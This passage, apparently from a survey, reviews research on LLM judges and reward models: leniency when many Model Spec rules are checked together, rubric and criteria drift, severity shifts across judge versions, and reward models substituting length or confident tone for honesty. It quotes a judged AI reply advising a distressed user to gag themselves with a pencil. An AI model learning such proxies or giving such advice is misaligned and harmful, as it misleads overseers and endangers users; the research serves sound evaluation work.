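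However, the judges were also more lenient on rules at OpenAI's highest level of authority, called root, which neither developers nor users can override. Liao and colleagues single out three of these: respecting the letter and spirit of instructions, acting within an agreed scope of autonomy, and trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. They report more lenient judgments on 12 of the other 17 root rules. All six judges were also less likely to find a violation of "No other objectives", which forbids a model from pursuing goals nobody gave it.

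On four rules, however, at least one judge was significantly stricter when it saw the full list. For some of the most serious rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, almost none of the 500 scenarios contained a violation, so the experiment can't show whether judges would apply them less strictly.

The researchers also used random subsets of the rules to see how inconsistency varies with the number of rules. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios when given two rules, and on 40 to 80 percent when given all 57.

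### Where the violation gets lost

The judges' overall verdicts almost never contradicted the judgments they made on individual rules in the same call. If a judge marked a rule as violated, it nearly always reported a violation overall. Judges can therefore combine their findings correctly, at least when the prompt tells them how, as it did here. They miss the violation earlier, when they assess the rule alongside the others.

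But the same-call judgments are not an independent check on the overall verdict. According to the summary of its reasoning on the melatonin case, Haiku first decided it saw no major violations and then went through the 57 rules, mostly settling on "no". If a judge fills in the list to fit a general impression, as in a halo effect, the list and the verdict will agree no matter how many violations the judge missed, and a developer who inspects the itemised report will find nothing wrong with it.

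The judges' reasoning suggests that they sometimes overlook a violation and sometimes notice it but let it pass. Haiku noted that the melatonin reply lacked advice to consult a pediatrician, but treated this as a minor concern. Gemma 4 31B seems to have overlooked a violation in another case, where a user who felt unreal asked for proof of being alive and the AI suggested touching the back of the throat with a pencil to trigger the gag reflex. Gemma flagged the risk of choking when it checked only the rule about imminent harm. When it checked the full list, its note on that rule mentioned grounding techniques and a referral to professional help, but not the pencil. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what decided its verdict, so these cases can't show how common each failure is.

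### Could false alarms explain the result?

The growth of inconsistency with the length of the list has a less worrying explanation. A single mistaken "yes" among 57 separate checks is enough to make a scenario inconsistent. Suppose each separate check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the errors are independent, and the full-ruleset judgment on a response that breaks no rule is always "no". The chance of at least one false alarm is then

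1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.44

With two rules, the chance is 2 percent. Inconsistency on clean responses would therefore rise from 2 to 44 percent even if judges read each rule as well in a long list as in a short one.

The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem. It measures how often the same judge finds one rule violated when checking it alone and when checking the full list, so errors on other rules can't accumulate. The two rates differ significantly for most rules, which means the surrounding rules change how judges assess a rule.

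Comparing a judge's assessments of a rule checked alone and as part of a list can't show which assessment is right. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of responses when it checks the rule alone and none when it sees the whole list, the comparison will show a 1-percentage-point shift towards leniency, even though the list made the judge more accurate.

Liao and colleagues ran two further checks for random errors. First, they counted a rule as violated only if at least three of the five repeated calls found a violation. With a 1 percent rate of random false alarms, fewer than 0.1 percent of clean responses would then have a false alarm on any of the 57 rules, but the measured inconsistency hardly changed. Second, they measured how often repeated judgments of the same scenario disagreed, averaging the rates for full-ruleset judgments and for the highest of the separate judgments. In the example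 above, random false alarms would raise this average from 2 percent with two rules to about 25 percent with 57, but the measured average stayed low and roughly constant.

Random false alarms are therefore not the main cause, but repeating the check doesn't remove an error that a judge makes every time. A judge that sees only the rule "Be creative" might always fail a plain answer about tax, even though nobody wanted creativity there. Consistent errors like this also add up over 57 rules, and the large shifts on style rules fit this explanation. Nobody has an answer key for the Model Spec, so it's unknown how many of the violations found in separate calls are real.

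The rise in inconsistency also doesn't prove that judges read each rule worse in a longer list, because small disagreements add up anyway. An average over criteria is better evidence, since adding criteria doesn't by itself raise it. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers to research questions from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For the judge Qwen3-32B, the average gap between a criterion's score alone and its score in a group grew from 0.20 points in groups of two to 0.36 in groups of eight, so the other criteria did disturb judgments more as the list grew.

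The direction of the score changes was less uniform than in Liao and colleagues' experiment. In one example from Yu and colleagues, grading all the criteria together raised a response's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2, so the two changes cancel out in the total.

A small share of changed verdicts also alters many reports. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass-or-fail checklists, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7 percent of criteria, but the whole checklist matched for only 36 percent of responses. When the researchers repeated the same evaluation, the judges agreed with themselves at least 98 percent of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference between modes.

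### When context should change the verdict

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that reading a rule in light of others can be right. Courts interpret a statute as a whole and try to make its provisions compatible. The 57 rules include "Be thorough but efficient" as well as "Be concise and conversational", so a long answer might fail the concision rule when judged on that rule alone and still be a fair compromise between the two.

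When laws conflict, the text or an established hierarchy usually determines which one applies. For example, the US Constitution puts federal law above state law. A judge model given an unranked list of rules resolves conflicts on its own, and the designers may never learn which rule it overrode. This matters most for rules they meant to be absolute.

To see whether an explicit ranking would help, the researchers restored OpenAI's five levels of authority and told the judges that higher rules override lower ones. Each separate call now showed one rule together with the rules ranked above it. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for the sixth. The researchers then stopped counting missed violations of any rule below the root level, since a higher rule might have overridden it. All six judges were still inconsistent on at least 20 percent of scenarios.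 Deference to higher-ranked rules therefore doesn't explain all the leniency, although some of the remaining disagreements could be errors in the separate checks.

### Prompting, training and rewriting the rules

The obvious remedy is to make the judge check the rules one by one. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts: a simple question about the whole list, one that encouraged the judge to consider every rule, and one that required a written verdict on each. With the simple question, some judges examined only the rules that looked suspicious, and one seemed to pick rules at random.

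| Judge | Inconsistency with simple prompt | Encouraged to check each rule | Required to write a verdict on each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Requiring written verdicts helped three judges (Olmo, GPT-OSS and Luna), hurt two (Muse Glimmer and Haiku) and made no difference to Gemma. Encouragement hurt none of them, but the improvement was significant for only three. Even with the best combination, a judge was inconsistent on 38 percent of scenarios.

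Training had a larger effect. The researchers used GRPO to reward Gemma when its full-ruleset judgment matched the result of its own earlier separate checks. On new scenarios, inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. The trained model changed 36.4 percent of its full-ruleset judgments but only 3.7 percent of its judgments on individual rules, so it had mostly learned to make its full-ruleset judgments match its separate ones. Liao and colleagues chose that direction and say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.

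A judge can become more consistent without judging better. The same method made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, far more consistent, but the model then answered "yes" to nearly every scenario. Such a judge's answer matches its separate checks whenever at least one of them finds a violation, but the judge is useless for telling good responses from bad ones.

Yu and colleagues also trained judges to make their whole-checklist verdicts match their one-at-a-time verdicts, and they had a similar problem. On HealthBench, their version of Qwen3-8B became more consistent, but its whole-checklist verdicts agreed less often with those of GPT-4.1, their reference judge (73.1 percent of the time, down from 77.3). Before training, the model's one-at-a-time verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1 only 72.9 percent of the time, so the model was being trained to match verdicts that agreed less with the reference than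 its whole-checklist verdicts already did.

Liao and colleagues' last remedy rewrites the rules without changing the judge. In their system, RuleForge, one AI agent proposes clearer wording while another searches for scenarios that the current wording leaves ambiguous. A penalty discourages changes to the rules' original intent. The researchers ran it ten times and tested the two rulesets with the highest training reward. With these rulesets, Gemma became consistent on 17.8 and 21.4 percent of new scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4.0 percent of those where it had been consistent.

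Both rulesets gained new rules for settling conflicts, but with opposite priorities. One puts the safety and legal rules above everything else, while the other puts the user's explicit instructions above those rules. Both received a perfect score for preserving the original intent, and Liao and colleagues consider both valid readings of the flat list. They add that the ruleset's designers should choose the hierarchy and that people should check every ruleset RuleForge produces. RuleForge's consistency score would not show that the safety rules had lost their priority.

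### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric?

Grading each criterion in a separate call can reduce interference from the others, but it does not guarantee more accurate grades. *Autorubric* uses separate calls by default to reduce halo and confusion between criteria, and separate calls halved the halo in an audit of essay scoring that the next section describes. Studies that compare separate and joint grading against reference labels have produced conflicting results.

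In *RubricEval* (2026), judges were more accurate when they assessed one checklist item at a time than when they assessed the whole checklist at once. The benchmark contained 3,486 judgments about whether responses followed instructions. Asking judges for explicit reasoning also improved accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found little difference overall between grading each criterion in a separate call and grading a text's whole rubric in a single call. They had three LLM judges make 5,003 judgments, each on one criterion for one text, and compared them with human labels. Each judge graded everything both ways. The texts came from nine datasets and included chemistry answers, medical conversations, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues.

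Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets), 4 showed a significant difference, 16 showed that the two modes were within 5 points of each other, and 7 were inconclusive. Whole-rubric grading raised accuracy on the essays by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to general questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies, though the evidence for these losses is weaker after accounting for the number of comparisons.

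| Judge | Cost of per-criterion grading relative to whole-rubric grading | Change in accuracy from whole-rubric grading, all datasets (points) | Change without the essays (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82 times | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.79 times | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.23 times | +0.3 | +1.2 |

None of the changes in the last column is clearly different from zero. The whole-rubric runs also took place eight days after the others, so an unannounced update to a model could have contributed to the differences.

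Leniency can improve accuracy, as it did with the essays. Luna and Gemini had scored them lower than the human raters did. When the judges saw the whole rubric, Luna's average shortfall fell from 1.28 to 1.05 levels on a five-level scale, and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.67. Judges that relax a criterion when they see the others may therefore be correcting for being too strict, so not every shift in Liao and colleagues' experiment is necessarily a loss.

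Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2 to 30.6 percent on syntax and from 12.0 to 26.0 percent on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent on cohesion. A developer who chose whole-rubric grading for its higher average accuracy would have made the judge worse on cohesion without knowing it.

Per-criterion grading needed 4.9 times as many requests as grading all the criteria together, but cost at most 1.82 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch think this is mostly because judges generate reasoning and explanations for every criterion either way, and that output makes up most of the bill. Some providers also charge less for instructions that many requests repeat.

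These rubrics averaged about five criteria per text, so the small differences in accuracy and the modest extra cost may not apply to a list of 57 rules. For a list that long, a developer could use separate calls only for the few rules that must never fail and have people review cases where the separate and full-list checks disagree. The reviewers would determine whether the judge had missed a violation when checking the full list or raised a false alarm when checking the rule separately.

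## Can a revised rubric or a new judge version shift the weights unnoticed?

Rubrics and judges rarely stay the same for long, because developers reword criteria that cause arguments and the companies that host judge models replace old versions. Editing a rubric can unintentionally change how much a criterion counts. A new judge version can score much more harshly or leniently than the old one, but the best study of such changes did not measure whether the weights of individual criteria also changed.

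### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term criteria drift for the way people change their criteria as they grade. In their study, nine practitioners who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks, while thinking aloud. They had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks for outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence.

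EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit or delete. The user then grades outputs with a thumbs up or down. Meanwhile, a language model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of them were.

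Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. For example, a grader applying a ban on hashtags might see "#Nike" in one output and "Nike" in another, and have to decide whether the ban covers both. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the original prompt. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

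The study covered nine experienced developers and one short task, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because new outputs keep raising questions.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria people wrote before seeing any outputs with the criteria they had afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and used five language models. Each wrote criteria for answers to three nutrition or algebra questions, then read three AI answers to each question and revised the criteria or added new ones.

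The experts started with substance, such as limits on added sugar, and paid more attention to presentation once they had seen the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their criteria about the safety of diets rose from 1.2 to 2.0, while those about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The later figures count only new or revised criteria, so the fall doesn't mean the dietitians abandoned their earlier criteria.

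### Learning, loss and old grades

Unlike the effects of fatigue, criteria drift can be an improvement. One dietitian read an answer that recommended diets they considered unsuitable, and added a rule against them. The rule expressed a standard the dietitian already held but hadn't thought to write down.

Other changes look more like overfitting, a possibility Szymanski and colleagues raise. After reading the answers, experts, lay users and language models all tended to write criteria about features the answers already had, such as headings or a worked example. An answer will score well on criteria copied from it, and those criteria can't reveal what it left out. The language models were the most prone to this and added no criteria about missing or incorrect content.

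Participants may have relaxed the rule about proper nouns because they realized that some useful names aren't proper nouns, or because they lowered the standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo usually produced. One way to tell is to ask whether they would also accept the looser rule for a model that could easily meet the strict one. If they wouldn't, the original criterion has lost weight because the model kept violating it. Criteria can also lose weight without any edit, as when evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues merged many criteria into a few general judgments.

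Grades from before a change also remain in the data. Suppose a grader grades 500 outputs and relaxes a rule after the first 200. Borderline outputs, which the grader rejected before the change and accepts after it, are spread evenly through the 500. The grader will have rejected 40 percent of them, though the old rule would have rejected all of them and the new rule none. If the first 200 outputs came from an older model and the rest from a newer one, the newer model will seem to have improved even if its outputs are no better.

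Several participants in Shankar and colleagues' study changed their earlier grades, which avoids this problem. But one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such labels look stable even though the grader's standard has changed. Recording the rubric version with each grade wouldn't reveal this kind of change, but it would let a developer find and regrade outputs graded before an official revision.

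### How maintenance can remove a criterion

A natural way to maintain a rubric is to reword or drop the criteria that graders disagree about. Honesty and good judgment are harder to define than a word limit, so they are likely to cause more disagreement. Several rounds of such editing could leave mostly criteria that are easy to score, and graders would agree more as the harder ones disappeared.

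The Rubric Failure Taxonomy, or RIFT, covers the faults that such editing tries to fix and those it can introduce. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues defined eight types of failure, and human annotators agreed on the labels 87 percent of the time. Aich and colleagues later expanded the list to nine. The last column below adds the ways each failure, or an attempt to repair it, can affect weights.

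| Failure | What is wrong | Possible effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Terms such as "clear" or "appropriate" lack a definition | A more precise replacement may cover only part of the quality |
| Ungrounded verification | Graders must check facts without a reference or procedure | The designer may drop the check |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | Splitting the item changes what each part earns |
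| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | The requirement has no weight |
| Rigid | An item is stricter or narrower than the task | Good responses lose credit for harmless differences |
| Redundant criteria | Several items score the same quality | That quality counts more than once |
| Hackability | A response can get top marks with length, keywords or other surface features | The surface feature takes over the weight of the real quality |
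| Misaligned | An item grades the wrong objective | Weight goes to something irrelevant |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Lesser items can make up for failing the main task | The main task counts too little |

Fixing one problem in a rubric can cause another. If a designer replaces "is honest" with "cites at least three sources", graders will agree more often, but a dishonest response can pass by citing three irrelevant sources.

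The claim that rubric maintenance favors easily scored criteria rests on argument, and RIFT research hasn't measured it. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics to make 720 faulty versions. Their experiment shows what each fault does to a rubric, but not which criteria survive when real teams revise one. Shankar and colleagues came closest to observing this directly. When EvalGen couldn't find a check that matched a participant's grades, participants deleted the criterion "without complaints", though some were interested in writing a check themselves. The researchers did not report how many criteria participants deleted this way.

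EvalGen's design can also lead users to delete a criterion because they overlooked it. The tool assumes that an output with a thumbs up satisfies every criterion, but three participants said it was hard to keep all the criteria in mind. Suppose a participant approves ten outputs without noticing that three are over the word limit. A correct word counter will fail those three, which exceeds the study's 20 percent limit on failing approved outputs, so EvalGen would reject the counter. The participant might then delete the word limit. This can happen even to a criterion that is easy to score, since a program can count words perfectly.

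Measures of rubric quality can fail to detect these losses. When Aich and colleagues deleted criteria, the average rated importance of the remaining ones held steady. Merging criteria raised the average relevance score, because a combined item touches on more of the task. The researchers also moved points from essential criteria to lesser ones without changing any wording. At the strongest setting, the essential criteria's share of the points fell from 72 to 8 percent. Measures designed to examine weights responded to this shift, but 16 of the 17 general quality measures did not.

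Using a language model to review a rubric can encourage unnecessary edits. When Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the fault in each rubric, if there was one, it called only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics sound. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had models look for RIFT failures in 1,135 criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. GPT-5.4 labelled 40.7 percent of the criteria subjective, while a majority of five judges did so for only 16.4 percent. A team that rewrote every flagged criterion could change more than twice as many by relying on GPT-5.4 alone as by following the panel's majority. Szymanski and colleagues also found that participants sometimes kept a criterion vague on purpose, to mark a question that people should discuss.

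### Small edits with large effects

Dixit and Hosseini also tested the effect of repairing bundled criteria. They replaced each P-point item that listed N requirements with N separate items worth P/N points each, then had the same judge regrade the same responses.

Suppose a four-point item with two requirements is split into two two-point items, and a response meets only one requirement. The response now earns 2 points, whereas before the split it earned 4 if the item asked for at least one requirement and 0 if it asked for both. In conversations with split items, splitting "at least one" items lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the model and the judge. Splitting "all" items raised them by 18.9 points in one test.

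These changes would be easy to miss on a leaderboard. When the same judge graded six models on the whole benchmark, splitting all the bundled items lowered average scores by at most 2.9 points and left the ranking unchanged. But the new scoring may not be what the physicians intended. If an item requires both a list of warning signs and an instruction to call an ambulance, splitting it gives half the credit to a response that lists the signs but omits the instruction.

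Splitting "at least one" items has the opposite effect on scores when the items are penalties. A response that commits one of several listed faults loses all the points before the split but only a fraction of them afterward. On MentalHealthBench, where 53 percent of the "at least one" items are penalties, splitting the bundled items raised most models' scores slightly. An edit meant to make grading more precise can therefore reduce the penalty for a harmful statement.

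*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits which pass standard validation can cut a judge's accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%.

Even an edit that leaves every criterion unchanged can change verdicts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent, and then converted the scores back. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its score 90.1 percent of the time when the scale stayed the same, but only 65.2 percent after the reversal. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points beyond the judge's usual inconsistency in 30 of the 35 combinations.

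Judges can also fail to respond to a change in a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to reverse the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of the pairs that involved the model Gemma and 32.2 percent of those that involved Llama. Some unchanged verdicts may be correct, depending on how the model reversed the criteria. For example, a response that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Still, a developer who revises a criterion can't assume the judge will follow the new wording.

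### New versions of a judge

A judge's behaviour can also change when the rubric stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* with 12 judges and 2,377 student essays, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 essays in English. Eleven judges scored every essay three times, but one became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays.

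The 12 judges differed greatly in severity. ENEM essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human scores from the websites that collected the essays, and the harshest scored 189 points below. But all the judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting the same number of points from every essay doesn't change a correlation, so correlations don't show how severe a judge is.

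In all five pairs of older and newer models in the study, the average ENEM score changed by more than chance could explain. The table also shows two measures of agreement with the human scores. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and, unlike a correlation, is affected by severity.

| Version change | Change in average score (points) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) | Correlation with human scores |
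|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version changes severity while weighted kappa stays practically the same. The results refuted this. Kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases, and in the fifth the data couldn't establish that it had stayed the same.

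A developer who monitors the wrong statistic could still miss these changes. Sonnet's correlation with human scores rose slightly even as its average fell by 133 points. Kappa can also stay about the same when a judge's average moves from one side of the human average to the other. Llama went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too harsh, so it ended up about as far from the human scores as before, and its kappa showed no clear change.

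Scoring the same essays with both versions is a more direct test. Sunkavalli simulated this with anchor sets of different sizes. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86 percent chance of detecting each of four of the five changes. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, took about 100 essays. The difference between versions varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, which can easily hide a 19-point change.

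Without such a check, a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline almost entirely, but individual scores remained inaccurate. Across all judges, correcting for average severity reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points.

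### Halo in the essay audit

Sunkavalli also measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after accounting for essay quality. In the planned comparison, the judges averaged 0.26 and trained human raters 0.15, a difference that barely met the study's threshold for saying that judges show more halo. But the judges scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters scored English essays on different traits.

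A later check, which compared judges and humans on the same English essays and traits, reversed the result. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while the two human raters had halos of 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the median judge had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge on either set had a larger halo than the human rater with the larger halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the estimates depend heavily on the method, and acknowledges running the second check only after seeing the first result.

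The evidence on reducing halo is clearer. Six inexpensive judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, using a separate call for each competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This experiment was not part of the original plan, and although the scores became less entangled, it does not show that they became more accurate.

### A change in severity is not a change in weights

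With a as general leniency and bᵢ as the weight of criterion i, as in the formula for drift in human raters, a new version of a judge changes the average score by

Δa + Δb₁X̄₁ + … + ΔbₖX̄ₖ

Here Δ is the change in each quantity and X̄ᵢ is the average quality of the essays on criterion i. Sonnet's 133-point drop could come entirely from a, in which case the new version is harsher but weights the criteria the same way. It could also come from one or more of the weights, and we can't tell which from an average alone.

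In the essay audit, more than severity may have changed between judge versions. If a new version subtracted the same amount from every essay, the score differences between versions would vary only because of randomness in scoring. With the audit's average randomness, those differences should have a standard deviation of about 35 points, but the actual figures were 47 to 104. The new versions therefore seem to have shifted some essays' scores more than others. Changed weights could explain this, but so could different interpretations of the text, and the 35-point estimate is rough because some judges score more randomly than others.

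Some changes affect severity and weights together. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a method for telling whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system it grades. One of the tests gave the judge a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when torn between two and to penalize every unsupported claim. The first instruction mainly affects severity, but the second could give factual accuracy more weight.

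Weights can also change while the average score stays the same, such as when a rater starts using only the middle of the scale on one criterion. A check for severity would miss this. To detect it, a developer would have to compare, for example, the gap between each version's scores for well-organised and badly organised essays.

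## How is a criterion lost between the labels and the reward model?

Developers often train reward models on raters' choices, and a choice doesn't record which criterion decided it. So if two qualities usually occur together, a reward model can learn one in place of the other and still match most of the choices.

### What a choice records

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

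P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training lowers the average penalty, −ln P, over the raters' choices. If A scores 2.2 points above B, the formula gives A a 90 percent chance of being chosen. The penalty is then about 0.1 if the rater chose A and 2.3 if the rater chose B.

A response that leads by 2.2 points because it is more honest is as likely to win as one that leads by the same margin because it is friendlier, and the dataset records both wins the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, so a feature that doesn't matter can look the same as one that does.

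Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt also doesn't change which one is chosen. Choices therefore can't show whether a response is good enough. If both responses contain lies, the rater still has to pick one, and the dataset then contains a dishonest response marked as better.

### When honesty and length go together

Suppose raters care only about honesty and choose the more honest response 90 percent of the time. The more honest response is also always longer, perhaps because it explains its caveats. A simple reward model uses both qualities:

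r(A) − r(B) = w₁h + w₂ℓ

Here h is 1 if A is more honest and −1 if B is, and ℓ is defined the same way for length. Because h and ℓ are always equal, the choices determine only the sum of the weights, which must be about 2.2. Weights of 2.2 for honesty and 0 for length fit the data exactly as well as 0 for honesty and 2.2 for length.

Now suppose the more honest response is longer in only 98 percent of pairs. A reward model that uses only honesty matches 90 percent of the choices, and one that uses only length matches 88.4 percent (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1). A developer who sees 88.4 percent has little reason to worry, but the length-only model gives the less honest response the higher score whenever that response is longer.

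With enough data, a reward model that recognized honesty perfectly could use the exceptional 2 percent to distinguish honesty from length. But length is much easier to recognize than a lie. Suppose the model can tell which response is more honest 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to length. When its estimate of honesty favors the shorter response, the longer one is actually more honest about 12 times as often as the shorter one (0.2 × 0.98 against 0.8 × 0.02). The weights that best fit the raters' choices are then about 0.25 for the honesty estimate and 1.90 for length, even with unlimited data and raters who don't care about length. On new responses whose length is unrelated to their honesty, this model would prefer the honest one only half the time, while its honesty estimate alone would have been right 80 percent of the time.

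*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. An irrelevant feature can gain influence because winning responses tend to have more of it, or because it correlates with a relevant feature that predicts which response wins. Both effects depend on the kind of pairs in the dataset, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

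A different kind of pair does help. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features, and pick the winner at random. In the example, a tie would be a short and a long answer that are equally honest. A reward model that relies on length will predict these random winners badly, so training reduces the weight it gives to length.

### Length and confidence in real reward models

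In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this kind of confusion. They had a language model answer a set of school mathematics problems, writing for each a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

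An older model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was long. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they may have overcorrected.

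All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. Training on such scores rewards a model for sounding certain even when it is wrong, a loss of honesty the developer never asked for.

Penalizing one unwanted feature may move the problem to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the length penalty did not change its confidence or accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

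### Feature imprints

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a reward model values particular qualities. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses, and two versions of OpenAssistant's reward model. OpenAssistant trained the earlier version on choices about web answers, summaries and simple instructions, and the later version on those choices plus HH-RLHF. The later version is also the older model that Fein and colleagues tested.

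GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features. Two were the target features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence, which a reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted this formula to the scores:

score = αᵢ + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + e

Here αᵢ is a baseline for pair i, which removes the effect of the conversation that both responses share, and e is the error. For a yes-or-no feature, tⱼ is 1 if the response has feature j and 0 otherwise. The feature imprint, βⱼ, is how many points the score changes when the response has feature j and the other labelled features stay the same. It estimates the feature's marginal weight. The table gives some imprints, including several from the appendix of Revel and colleagues' longer 2024 version.

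| Feature | Imprint before training on HH-RLHF | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

The later model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2, so an imprint of 2.09 is substantial. Training on HH-RLHF clearly taught the model to reward harmlessness. The imprint of harmlessness is nearly twice that of helpfulness, but the two contribute more equally to the spread of scores because harmlessness varies less across responses. About 92 percent of responses are harmless, while about 74 percent are helpful. On their own, harmlessness and helpfulness would produce standard deviations of about 0.57 and 0.47 points, respectively.

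Honesty was not one of the dataset's targets, and its imprint is slightly negative. Yet raters chose honest responses a little more often, since GPT-4 Turbo labelled 96.3 percent of the preferred responses as honest and 93.5 percent of the rejected ones. Confounding can explain this mismatch. If honest responses win mainly when they are also helpful and harmless, those two features already predict the preference and honesty adds little. The negative imprint doesn't show that the model penalizes honesty, because GPT-4 Turbo had to judge honesty from the conversation alone.

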